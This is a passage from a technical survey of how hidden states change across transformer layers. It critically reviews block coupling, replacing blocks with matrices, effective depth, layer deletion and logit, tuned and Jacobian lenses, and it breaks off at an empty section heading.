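Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, looked in more than 30 language models for the shared singular vectors that Li and Papyan had found in image classifiers. They used the Jacobian of the update alone. Let $U_{l'}$ and $V_{l'}$ hold the top $K$ output and input directions of block $l'$, and let $S_l$ hold the top $K$ singular values $s_1, \dots, s_K$ of block $l$ on its diagonal. The coupling between the two blocks is

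$$1 - \frac{\lVert U_{l'}^\top J_l V_{l'} - S_l\rVert_F}{\sum_k s_k}$$

Coupling equals 1 when both blocks have the same top directions. It was low in untrained models and grew throughout training, most strongly between neighbouring layers. Average coupling accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' benchmark scores, more than parameter count, depth or width did.

Part of that correlation may come from the formula. If two blocks share no directions and the singular values are equal, the coupling score is $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$ rather than 0. Aubry and colleagues set $K$ to a tenth of the width for the benchmark comparison, so this value is about 0.93 for a model of width 2,048 and 0.95 for one of width 4,096. It is lower when a few singular values dominate. Width can't be the whole explanation, since it predicts the benchmark scores less well than coupling does. But the comparison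 still mixes the effect of shared directions with that of the spread of the singular values.

Better models also differ in their data and length of training, either of which could raise both coupling and scores. A test on small image transformers has the same problem. Coupling accounted for 93% of the variation in accuracy, but the data points were successive checkpoints from three training runs, and both quantities rise during training. *Gradient Smoothing* comes closer to a causal test by averaging the updates of neighbouring layers during training. It reports faster convergence and better generalisation in language models, image classifiers and diffusion models, along with a more orderly change in representations over depth. However, smoothing could help by making optimisation steadier, even if the more orderly change has no value of its own.

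Aubry and colleagues also measured how straight each token's path through the layers is. They gave every step length 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance from start to finish, so a straight path scores 1 and a path of $L$ mutually perpendicular steps scores $\sqrt{L}$. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. Training straightens the paths, but at 4.25 a token still ends up less than a quarter as far from its start as a straight path would take it. Before this rescaling, step lengths usually grow exponentially through the layers, whereas in image classifiers they are even. Exponential growth would result if every block multiplied a component by $1+s$, since $l$ blocks would then multiply it by $(1+s)^l$.

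Coupling seems to conflict with another result from Fernando and Guitchounts, who found that one layer's main output directions overlap with the next layer's main input directions no more than chance. Both results can hold if blocks share one set of input directions and a different set of output directions. That explanation works less well for the late layers, whose input and output directions largely coincide once the identity is included. The conflict in those layers may come from differences between the two methods.

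### Replacing a run of blocks with one matrix

A practical test of linearity is to take blocks out, put a matrix in their place and see how well the model still works. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, did this for runs of consecutive blocks. They chose the run whose start and end had the smallest cosine distance, then used a few thousand texts to fit a matrix $T$ to the output $M$ of the last feed-forward network before the gap:

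$$M\,T + Y \approx h_{\text{end}}$$

Here $Y$ is the stream that this network's output joins, and $h_{\text{end}}$ is the state after the removed blocks. Since $T$ can merge with the network's existing output matrix, the shortened model needs no extra parameters or retraining.

Removing 8 of the 32 blocks in Llama 3 8B Instruct gave these results, with accuracy averaged over six sets of questions and perplexity measured on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word:

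| In place of the eight blocks | Accuracy relative to the full model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, nothing removed | 100% | 3.1 |
| Nothing | 82.5% | 2,217 |
| Rotation or reflection | 85.7% | 701 |
| Separate scaling of each coordinate | 88.4% | 89 |
| Any matrix, least squares | 89.6% | 21 |
| Any matrix, fitted to maximise cosine | 90.9% | 15.9 |

The matrix repairs most of the damage to word prediction, but perplexity is still five times that of the full model. Random guessing on these questions would score about 37.5%, more than half the full model's 70%, so raw accuracy overstates how much performance remains. Counting only accuracy above chance, deletion keeps roughly 62% of the full model's score and the best matrix keeps about 80%. When Shopkhoev and colleagues removed half of the model, accuracy with the matrix fell to 38.6%, which is close to chance.

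They infer from the table that scaling matters more than rotation. The test does not quite show this, because $T$ acts only on one feed-forward network's output. That output must replace the updates of eight whole blocks, and a pure rotation cannot make it larger. A fairer test would allow a rotation and one overall scale factor. Applying an unrestricted matrix to the whole stream instead lowered perplexity further, to 13.5.

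Larger models lost less accuracy. With a quarter of the parameters removed, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model kept 88% of its accuracy, an 8-billion one kept 92% and a 70-billion one kept 97%. Accuracy also depended on the texts used for fitting. The 8B model kept 91% with a matrix fitted on instructions and answers, but 83% with one fitted on ordinary web pages.

Salfati's replacement experiments show why a matrix that fits well on familiar text may still be a poor substitute for a block when its inputs change. Replacing Mistral 7B's last block with a matrix raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks one after another, each with its own matrix, raised it by 151, and $R^2$ fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Each replacement slightly changes the states that reach the next block, so the next matrix receives inputs that the original model would not have produced. Using a single matrix for a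 whole run of blocks, as in *ReplaceMe*, prevents these changes from accumulating within the run. The same problem arises in interpretability when a researcher intervenes by adding a vector to the residual stream. The later layers then receive states outside the range on which the matrix was fitted, so its score on ordinary text does not guarantee a correct prediction.

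## How much the hidden state changes over the whole depth

Small steps can add up to a large change, so comparing neighbouring layers does not show how much a representation changes between the first layer and the last. Gahtan and colleagues compare every pair of layers and condense the result into one number, which they call effective depth. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured score between 1 and 2, whether they have 6 layers or 64. A residual stream keeps the score below 2 even when every layer adds something completely new, so these low scores do not show that most of the layers do nothing.

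### One number for all pairs of layers

Let $\hat\varrho(k)$ be the average CKA between layers that are $k$ steps apart:

$$\hat\varrho(k) = \frac{1}{L-k}\sum_{l=1}^{L-k}\mathrm{CKA}(H_l, H_{l+k})$$

where $H_l$ is the table of representations after layer $l$. Effective depth combines these averages over all distances:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L+2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(L-k)\,\hat\varrho(k)}$$

The formula comes from statistics, where it estimates how many independent measurements are equivalent to a series of correlated ones. The weight $L-k$ is the number of pairs of layers at distance $k$, so multiplying it by the average $\hat\varrho(k)$ gives a sum over those pairs, and the whole denominator is the sum of CKA over all pairs. Effective depth is therefore one over the mean CKA of all $L^2$ pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. It equals 1 if the cloud of points has the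 same shape at every layer, even if each layer rotates it, and $L$ if no two layers are at all similar.

### What addition produces by itself

Suppose that every layer adds an update with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the updates of different layers are uncorrelated across inputs. The state after layer $l$ is then a sum of $l$ updates with covariance $l\Sigma$. A later layer $m$ has covariance $m\Sigma$. The two states have their first $l$ updates in common and nothing else, so the covariance between them is $l\Sigma$, and

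$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_l,H_m) = \frac{\lVert l\Sigma\rVert_F^2}{\lVert l\Sigma\rVert_F\,\lVert m\Sigma\rVert_F} = \frac{l}{m}$$

For a given $m$, these values add up to $(m-1)/2$ over all earlier layers. Adding over $m$ as well gives $L(L-1)/4$, the mean over all pairs is $(L+1)/2L$, and

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

This is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 at any depth. Layers 31 and 32 have a CKA of 0.97, even though the last update is unrelated to everything before it. So high similarity between layers comes largely from adding each update to the existing hidden state, and it does not show that the layers do nothing.

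Gahtan and colleagues use $2L/(L+1)$ as a reference value and measure how far below it each model falls. One assumption that affects how to read that gap is that the layers' updates are uncorrelated, which is a stronger condition than being perpendicular. If each layer added a new random rotation of the embedding, the updates would be nearly perpendicular in a wide network, but each would arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another. That arrangement would hardly change with depth, and effective depth would be close to 1.

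The assumption of equal covariance matters too. If each layer instead wrote an uncorrelated update into its own set of coordinates, the size of the state's covariance would grow as $\sqrt{l}$, CKA between layers $l$ and $m$ would be $\sqrt{l/m}$, and a 32-layer model would have an effective depth of 1.46. This is about 25% below the reference, even though no layer repeats another. A gap of this size is therefore poor evidence of redundancy unless someone also measures the updates.

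### Sixteen language models

Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through sixteen open models and averaged the token vectors of each passage at every layer. Fifteen models fell below the reference by 21% to 44%. These are seven of the sixteen:

| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference | Gap | Gap with tokens scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 26% | 42% |
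| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 21% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | −18% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32% | 44% |

Gemma-3-12b is the only model above the reference, and each of the earlier controls for extreme values moves it below. Gahtan and colleagues describe the gaps as clustering by model family, but based on the last column, a few very long token vectors appear to cause much of the difference between families. After controlling for these vectors, the seven models lie between 34% and 45%.

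To find the source of the gap, they made the reference more realistic in steps. They first gave the updates their measured sizes but kept them uncorrelated, which did not close the gap in any model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the reference to about 2.5, further from the measured 1.48. They then added the measured similarity between updates, which lowered the Llama reference to about 1.06. In all sixteen models, the reference was now below the measured value, so correlations between updates more than account for the gap. Real hidden states vary more than a model with only the average correlations would predict.

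The separate-coordinates explanation also does not fit a direct measurement, in which the CKA between neighbouring layers' updates averaged 0.60 to 0.85 in six models. Because CKA ignores rotation, the updates may arrange the inputs similarly without pointing in similar directions.

Effective depth can be low even without training. A layer with random weights roughly preserves the arrangement of its inputs while rotating it, as in the rotated-copy case above, so low values are expected. Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of about 1.11 with random weights, and training raises it. Training lowers Qwen3.5-4B's from 1.50 to 1.09 and hardly changes OLMo-2-7B's.

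How the gap changes during training also differs by model family. In OLMo-2-7B and 13B, it stays between 40% and 43% at every measured checkpoint, up to 5 trillion training tokens for the larger model. In Pythia-1.4B, it shrinks from 44% after 2 billion training tokens to 26% after 300 billion. Growing massive activations may partly explain this drop, since scaling the token vectors to equal length brings the final gap back to 42%.

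Gahtan and colleagues tested the residual connection's role by weakening it. They trained a 12-layer character-level model on Shakespeare and multiplied the residual stream by $\gamma$ before adding each attention or MLP output.

| $\gamma$ | Effective depth | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 3.46 (best 1.56, before overfitting) |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 3.22 | 3.35 |

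A model that learns only how common each character is reaches a loss of 3.35, so the last two networks had failed to train. Their effective depth was already higher at initialisation, which supports the view that carrying the stream forward keeps layers similar. The result for 0.75 complicates this view, because effective depth is unchanged even though only a thousandth of the embedding is left after 24 such multiplications. At least in this tiny model, the layers can apparently maintain the shape of the cloud without the shortcut delivering the original vectors.

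### Deleting layers

If similarity doesn't show which layers matter, removing them might. Veit and colleagues had found that image classifiers with residual connections survive the loss of single blocks, and in 2024 two groups reported something similar for language models. Men and colleagues, whose method Gahtan and colleagues describe, ranked blocks by one minus the cosine similarity between a block's input and output, and removed those with the lowest scores. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much loss on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, though mathematics suffered, according to Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

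Perplexity gives a less generous picture. Gahtan and colleagues skipped layers in Llama-3.1-8B in the order given by the cosine ranking, then repeated the test with a ranking based on how much removing each layer changes effective depth:

| Layers skipped, of 32 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, cosine ranking | 4.6 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 18.5 | 56.1 |
| Perplexity, effective-depth ranking | 4.6 | 662 | 34,625 | 89,183 | 487,295 |

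None of the eight models tested could lose more than two layers before perplexity rose by over 10%. Multiple-choice accuracy can survive deletions that raise perplexity because a question only requires the right option to score higher than three others, while perplexity depends on the probability of every word. *ReplaceMe* also found that most of the accuracy survived a deletion that ruined word prediction.

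The second ranking is far worse than the first, so effective depth is not useful for deciding which layers to remove, though Gahtan and colleagues never proposed it for that. It is also weak evidence of how capable a model is. Among the five Qwen3.5 models, a lower ratio of effective depth to layer count correlates with a higher MMLU score ($r = -0.90$), but the better models are also larger and some are deeper, and dividing by a larger layer count automatically lowers the ratio.

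### Why later layers have less influence

Because pre-norm does not rescale the stream itself, the stream grows as layers add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that late layers must therefore add much longer vectors to change the stream's direction as much as early layers can. If $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the stream's length is about $\sqrt{L}$, so the thirty-second layer adds its vector to a stream of length 5.6.

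The rescaling also makes the block less sensitive to changes in its input. If the stream is twice as long, the same small change alters the rescaled copy half as much, so the Jacobian of the update is halved. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) found that nearly half the layers in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models contribute less than expected, and they attribute this to the reduced sensitivity. They argue that the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth, which drives the Jacobians of deep blocks towards the identity.

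A growing residual stream weakens later layers only if their updates grow more slowly than the stream does. If the stream gets 20% longer at every layer, each update must be at least 20% as long as the stream it is added to, however deep the layer. Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay could slow the updates' growth, because it discourages the large weights that later layers would need to keep up.

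Experiments that vary depth directly are more convincing than comparisons of released models. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-norm models of equal width and different depths. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer and less effective, more redundant layers. Extra layers can still help at ordinary depths despite this weakening. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. One direct remedy is to divide each block's rescaled input by the square root of its depth. This may not work as intended, since *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it concentrated computation in earlier layers.

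### What the second half of a language model does

Csordás and colleagues studied what late layers contribute, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B and on ten arithmetic word problems. They divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the residual stream. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. In much of the first half, updates had a negative cosine with the stream, so they partly cancelled it. The cosine turned positive at the same point where the ratio dropped, and updates in the second half mostly reinforced the stream.

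They then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping an early layer changed these updates a lot, while skipping one from the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers mattered as much as the others for predicting the next token. Each late layer therefore seems to make its own adjustment to the prediction, without building on the results of the other late layers.

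A variant of the test skipped the layer only for tokens up to some position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a change at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in higher layers, and a late layer has few layers above it. But that decline would be gradual, and the measured effect dropped abruptly near the middle. Starting at about the same depth, applying the model's output step early gave nearly the final list of likely next tokens.

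If models used depth to combine intermediate results, they should rely on later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this by averaging layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens. The average did not rise with the number of reasoning steps a question required or with the difficulty of mathematics problems. They used only 20 examples per level, but *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using an earlier measure, also called effective depth. That measure did not increase on harder tasks or in models trained for long reasoning, and its ratio to layer count was roughly constant across model sizes.

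Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes things that a shallower one does not. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, and they infer that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. The evidence for this is weaker than for their other claims, because the error of a linear map depends mainly on high-variance directions. Salfati's experiments on GPT-2 showed that much of what a model's predictions depend on can lie outside those directions. If the larger model stored the result of a new computation in a small part of the stream, it would hardly affect the match.

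The pattern also doesn't seem to be inherent in transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, the models did use later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers, and in models that were not trained to predict the question. They examined only four problems, so this result is tentative. Depth also remains useful in practice. Across 132 base models, deeper ones scored better on a public leaderboard, even after controlling for other aspects of scale.

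### Can geometry identify the most useful layer?

To detect a property of a text, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads the representations at one layer. The final layer is the default choice, but it is often not the best. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) cites *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025), which used measures such as entropy and curvature to show that middle layers often do better. Finding the best layer normally means labelling data and training a probe at every layer, but Batra and colleagues tried to predict it from geometry alone.

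They first located the best layer in 25 models with 66 to 581 million parameters, using 13 datasets. Its position depended heavily on how they turned a text's token vectors into one vector. When they averaged the token vectors, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of cases. When they used the special summary token that models such as BERT put at the start of a text, it was in the last third in 67% of cases. The tasks in the two groups were not identical, but a layer's usefulness seems to depend on how one extracts a single vector from it as well as on what it contains.

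Their Stable Geometry Index scores each layer by adding four terms, which they rescale across the layers of a model. The first is capacity, which rewards a high effective rank. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the layer's table of representations and $\pi_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \pi_i\log\pi_i\Big)$$

It equals $k$ when $k$ directions carry equal weight and the rest carry none. A residual term gives a higher score when the singular values do not follow a power law. A stability term gives a higher score when the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is small and the local dimension is high. Local dimension is estimated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. The last term does not depend on the representations and is highest for layers about 80% of the way up.

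The tests of the index covered 383 combinations of model, dataset and probe settings, using 12 encoders (models that process a whole text at once instead of generating it from left to right).

| Method of choosing a layer | Gain over final layer, percentage points | Choice among the three best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0 | 39% |
| Highest effective rank | 0.45 | 43% |
| Full index | 1.20 | 52% |
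| Index without capacity | 0.00 | 45% |
| Index without residual term | 0.72 | 47% |
| Index without stability | 0.94 | 48% |
| Index without depth term | 0.73 | 45% |
| Best layer in hindsight | 3.00 | 100% |

The index achieves 40% of the possible gain without any labels. In 84 of the combinations, it selected a layer in the first fifth of the model and gained 2.3 points on average, so one could discard most of the network for those tasks. On a subset of the tests, it also beat a learned mixture of all layers, which did worse than the final layer alone.

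Over a third of the gain disappears without the depth term, which encodes a rule of thumb from earlier probing studies and doesn't measure geometry. Batra and colleagues also ran the ablations on the same 383 combinations as the main test, so they can't show that this formula would perform best on new data. For models that write text from left to right, the kind that most interpretability research studies, the gain was only 0.11 points, measured on four small models with only multiple-choice questions.

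Every geometric term in the index describes the shape of one layer's cloud, and "stable" refers to how evenly that cloud fills its directions, not to whether geometry is preserved from layer to layer. A layer could score well even if it completely rearranged its inputs. The index's modest success is evidence that a layer's own geometry can help in choosing which layer to use, but it doesn't show whether preserving geometry makes layers more useful.

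The hidden state's path through the layers might be a better guide. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, followed 150 short prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured each path's total length and its curvature, the average angle between one step and the next. The paths turned by 41 to 48 degrees per step for reasoning prompts and by 15 to 18 degrees for slight variations on a word or phrase. Neighbouring layers were least similar in the first quarter of the model and most similar in the middle half, and similarity fell slightly near the end. Pandey and colleagues suggest using these three phases to choose where to intervene.

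They did not test whether the middle layers are the best place. The link between curvature and reasoning is also uncertain, because they used a single token for some prompts and an average over tokens for others, which could itself make curvature differ between prompt types. They also plot how the two meanings of an ambiguous word separate with depth, but the caption attributes a figure to "mock data". Their numbers need replication before anyone relies on them.

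### Different geometry, similar content

Another problem with global measures such as effective rank is that two good models can have very different values. State-space models process text without attention, updating a fixed-size summary token by token, but like transformers they have layers that add to a residual stream. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared two state-space models, Mamba and FalconMamba, with the transformers Pythia and Falcon at matching sizes.

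In the transformers, one principal component dominated the stream. In the state-space models, variance was spread much more evenly, and effective rank was higher at nearly every layer. In Jamba2, a hybrid that alternates the two kinds of layer, the dominant component grew after each attention layer and shrank again over the following Mamba layers, which points to attention as the cause. This also means that a network can work even when the overall shape of the cloud changes back and forth with depth.

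The two kinds of model differed much less in the information they held than in their global geometry. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed each layer's representations through a narrow bottleneck, put the reconstructions back into the model, and measured how much its predictions changed. At equal bottleneck widths, the predictions of Pythia and Mamba changed by similar amounts at every layer except Mamba's last. Probes for facts such as a person's occupation or a country's official language also needed about the same number of dimensions in both models. Removing the largest principal components hurt the probes about equally in both, so the transformer's dominant direction doesn't seem to hold an unusual share of these facts.

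The two architectures also grouped inputs similarly. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz first rescaled each model's directions to equal variance so that a dominant component would not determine the score. CKA between the models was then low over general text but high among examples of a single relation, such as occupations. Individual tokens had many of the same nearest neighbours in both models at corresponding depths. This local similarity appeared after about 4% of Pythia's training, while the overall spread of variance settled after about 25%. A change in effective rank may thus reflect a layer's architecture more than the information available there, which matters when choosing a layer to probe. These tests show what a probe can extract, but Ben-Artzy and Schwartz point out that they do not establish what the models use when generating text.

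## Reading early layers with the output vocabulary

Researchers train a separate probe for each layer, so a probe can succeed whatever coordinate frame its layer uses. A lens is a stricter test of whether layers share a frame, because it applies the model's own output step, which normally runs only after the last layer, to an earlier hidden state. The result should be sensible words if all layers share a frame, and gibberish if they don't, unless the lens corrects for the difference. The logit lens applies no correction, the tuned lens fits one to data, and the Jacobian lens calculates one from the model's derivatives.

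### The logit lens

To predict the next token, a transformer normalises its last hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In *interpreting GPT*, a blog post from 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied the same step to the earlier layers of GPT-2:

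$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The final state is $h_l$ plus the updates of all later layers, so this amounts to setting those updates to zero.

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, 1,600 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top, and the later layers refined the order. After "model with 175", for example, the lens gave "million" in earlier layers, but the final prediction was a comma.

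As nostalgebraist points out, the lens could have produced gibberish, because a model can compute exactly the same function even if each layer first rotates its input. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 mostly keeps the same coordinate system across layers. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave its input unchanged, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. Li and Papyan also used this effect of weight decay to explain why amplification is spread over many blocks in image classifiers.

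GPT-2's first layer is an exception. The model uses the same matrix for input and output, so applying the lens to an embedding returns the input token. After the first layer, the readout is closer to the final prediction than to the input, which fits the large change that Song and Zhong measured there. The input token often still ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so some trace of it remains.

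The lens also misses information that the model has kept. When a text repeats a phrase that ends in "plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks low in the lens's output until the last few layers. To copy the word, the model must hold it somewhere in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode.

### Where it fails

The logit lens works relatively well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it works poorly on several other models. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word at more than half the layers was often the input token.

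If decoding an early layer returns the input token in a model that uses the same matrix for input and output, the original embedding is still present in its original coordinates and outweighs what the layers have added. This failure to predict the next token therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the coordinate system has changed.

The logit lens can also be biased towards certain tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predicted probabilities and the model's real output probabilities over many positions, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

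A constant vector in the residual stream would cause this kind of bias. Suppose every hidden state at a layer is a text-dependent part plus a fixed offset $m$. The offset adds $W_U m$ to the scores, up to the scaling from normalisation, and so favours the same tokens in every text. Later layers may normally cancel it, but the lens skips those layers. Such an offset can ruin the readout even if the frame doesn't change, because the directions that distinguish texts keep their meanings.

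Belrose and colleagues also found changes that an offset can't explain. In Pythia-12B, two outlier coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Even after they removed these outliers, the covariance matrices differed more between layers that were farther apart.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by fitting a matrix $A_l$ and a constant $b_l$ for each layer:

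$$\mathrm{tuned}(h_l) = \mathrm{lens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Its documentation, *Tuned Lens*, gives the reason for this step, which is that representations may rotate, shift or stretch between layers. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{tuned}(h_l)\big)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own prediction. The target is what the model will say, whether or not that is correct, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't know. Belrose and colleagues started each matrix at the identity and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

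In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity throughout the models. It also worked on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, so fine-tuning had changed little of what the lens relies on. The LLaMA lens matched the Vicuna lens on chat data, and its KL divergence on web text was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher.

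Belrose and colleagues then applied the correction for one layer of Pythia-12B to the others, which directly tests whether one readout works at several layers. Predictions worsened only slightly at neighbouring layers and more at distant ones. They also worsened more where the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between covariance similarity and the loss in performance was −0.78). Part of that correlation is expected, since layers that are far apart differ more by both measures. But unlike CKA, their covariance comparison can detect a rotation.

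The tuned lens's success doesn't by itself show that the layers use different frames. If later layers always turn "France" into "Paris" in certain contexts by a roughly linear step, $A_l$ can learn that step too. The fitted matrix then combines a translation between frames with computation that the model hasn't yet done at layer $l$.

The tuned lens's constant can also account for most of its advantage over the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's direction for a word had a cosine of about 0.9 with the logit lens's direction. Without the constant, the two lenses gave almost the same readouts. The tuned lens predicted better in those layers because it had learned an average answer, which is the same for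 every text. A tuned lens's matrix usually starts at the identity, so if it stays close to the identity, that may only mean that changing it did little to improve predictions during training.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures what later layers do to a small change. Suppose we nudge the hidden state at layer $l$ and token position $t$. The nudge passes up through the later layers and, by attention, also reaches later positions. To first order, the final state at a position $t'$ changes by the Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'}/\partial h_{l,t}$ times the nudge. This matrix depends on the text, so they average it over source positions, over the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

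$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The readout replaces all later layers with this one matrix:

$$\mathrm{lens}_J(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

Each row of $W_U J_l$ is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction at layer $l$ that most increases the token's score on average, at the current position or later in the text. If $J_l$ is the identity, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

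The averaging is meant to keep only what later layers do consistently across contexts. If a direction raises the score for "king" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the effects cancel, and the word's J-lens vector has no component along that direction. On tasks designed by Gurnee and colleagues, lenses fitted on as few as 10 passages already beat the logit and tuned lenses, and more data brought modest gains. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop the calculation one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

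The J-lens crudely approximates the layers it replaces. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole hidden state by it. The lens also has no constant term. If the later layers computed exactly $Ah + b$, the average Jacobian would be $A$ and the readout would omit $b$, the part that helped the tuned lens most in early layers.

This may be one reason the J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider that "a feature rather than a defect", since they want to find concepts the model is using but may not be about to output. One example is a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments before 58% of the network's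 depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, skipping the intermediate step.

They repeated this comparison on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, such as the planned rhyme of a couplet or a partial result in arithmetic. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions and word associations and substantial for the other four sets. Some of that lead may come from counting effects on later tokens, which the logit lens ignores, rather than from correcting the frame better. Gurnee and colleagues tried variants that count only the current token or only later ones, and report that their qualitative results held.

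### Four ranges of layers

How well the logit lens and J-lens agree in Sonnet 4.5 depends strongly on depth:

| Depth | Agreement between their top words | Typical readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Almost none | Noise from both |
| 38–58% | Low | Intermediate concepts from the J-lens, mostly fragments from the logit lens |
| 62–92% | Rising | Intermediate concepts from both |
| Last few layers | Nearly complete | The next token from both |

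The directions behind the readouts follow a similar pattern. In the first third of the layers, the J-lens vector for a word is almost perpendicular to its logit-lens vector. Their average cosine similarity rises to around 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the depth and approaches 1 at the end.

CKA between the sets of J-lens vectors at different layers also shows an early block, a long middle block and a short late block. The high scores within the middle block show that the vectors keep their arrangement relative to one another across those layers, but they don't show whether each vector keeps its direction.

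The content changes again in the last layers. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens word was "orange" over a range of middle layers, then switched to "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. A lens that works well at the end of the network is therefore decoding a different kind of content there, in a coordinate frame that also suits it better.

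It is unclear whether the noise in the first third of the layers comes from the model or from the lens. The J-lens vectors there lie in a small subspace, as one might expect from the low effective rank of the Jacobian products that Fernando and Guitchounts measured. Early layers are also furthest from the output, so a single average matrix is least likely to be accurate there.

In an experiment that didn't use the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings, in 40 sentences and for 16 pairs of countries. They measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two pure inputs. In early layers, its position shifted in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it jumped to one country or the other. Something in the model therefore changes at the depth where J-lens readouts become meaningful. The geometry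 changes too, since the middle layers separate inputs that the early layers kept close together. The experiment can't rule out that early layers hold words in a form that a better lens could read.

### Swapping one word for another

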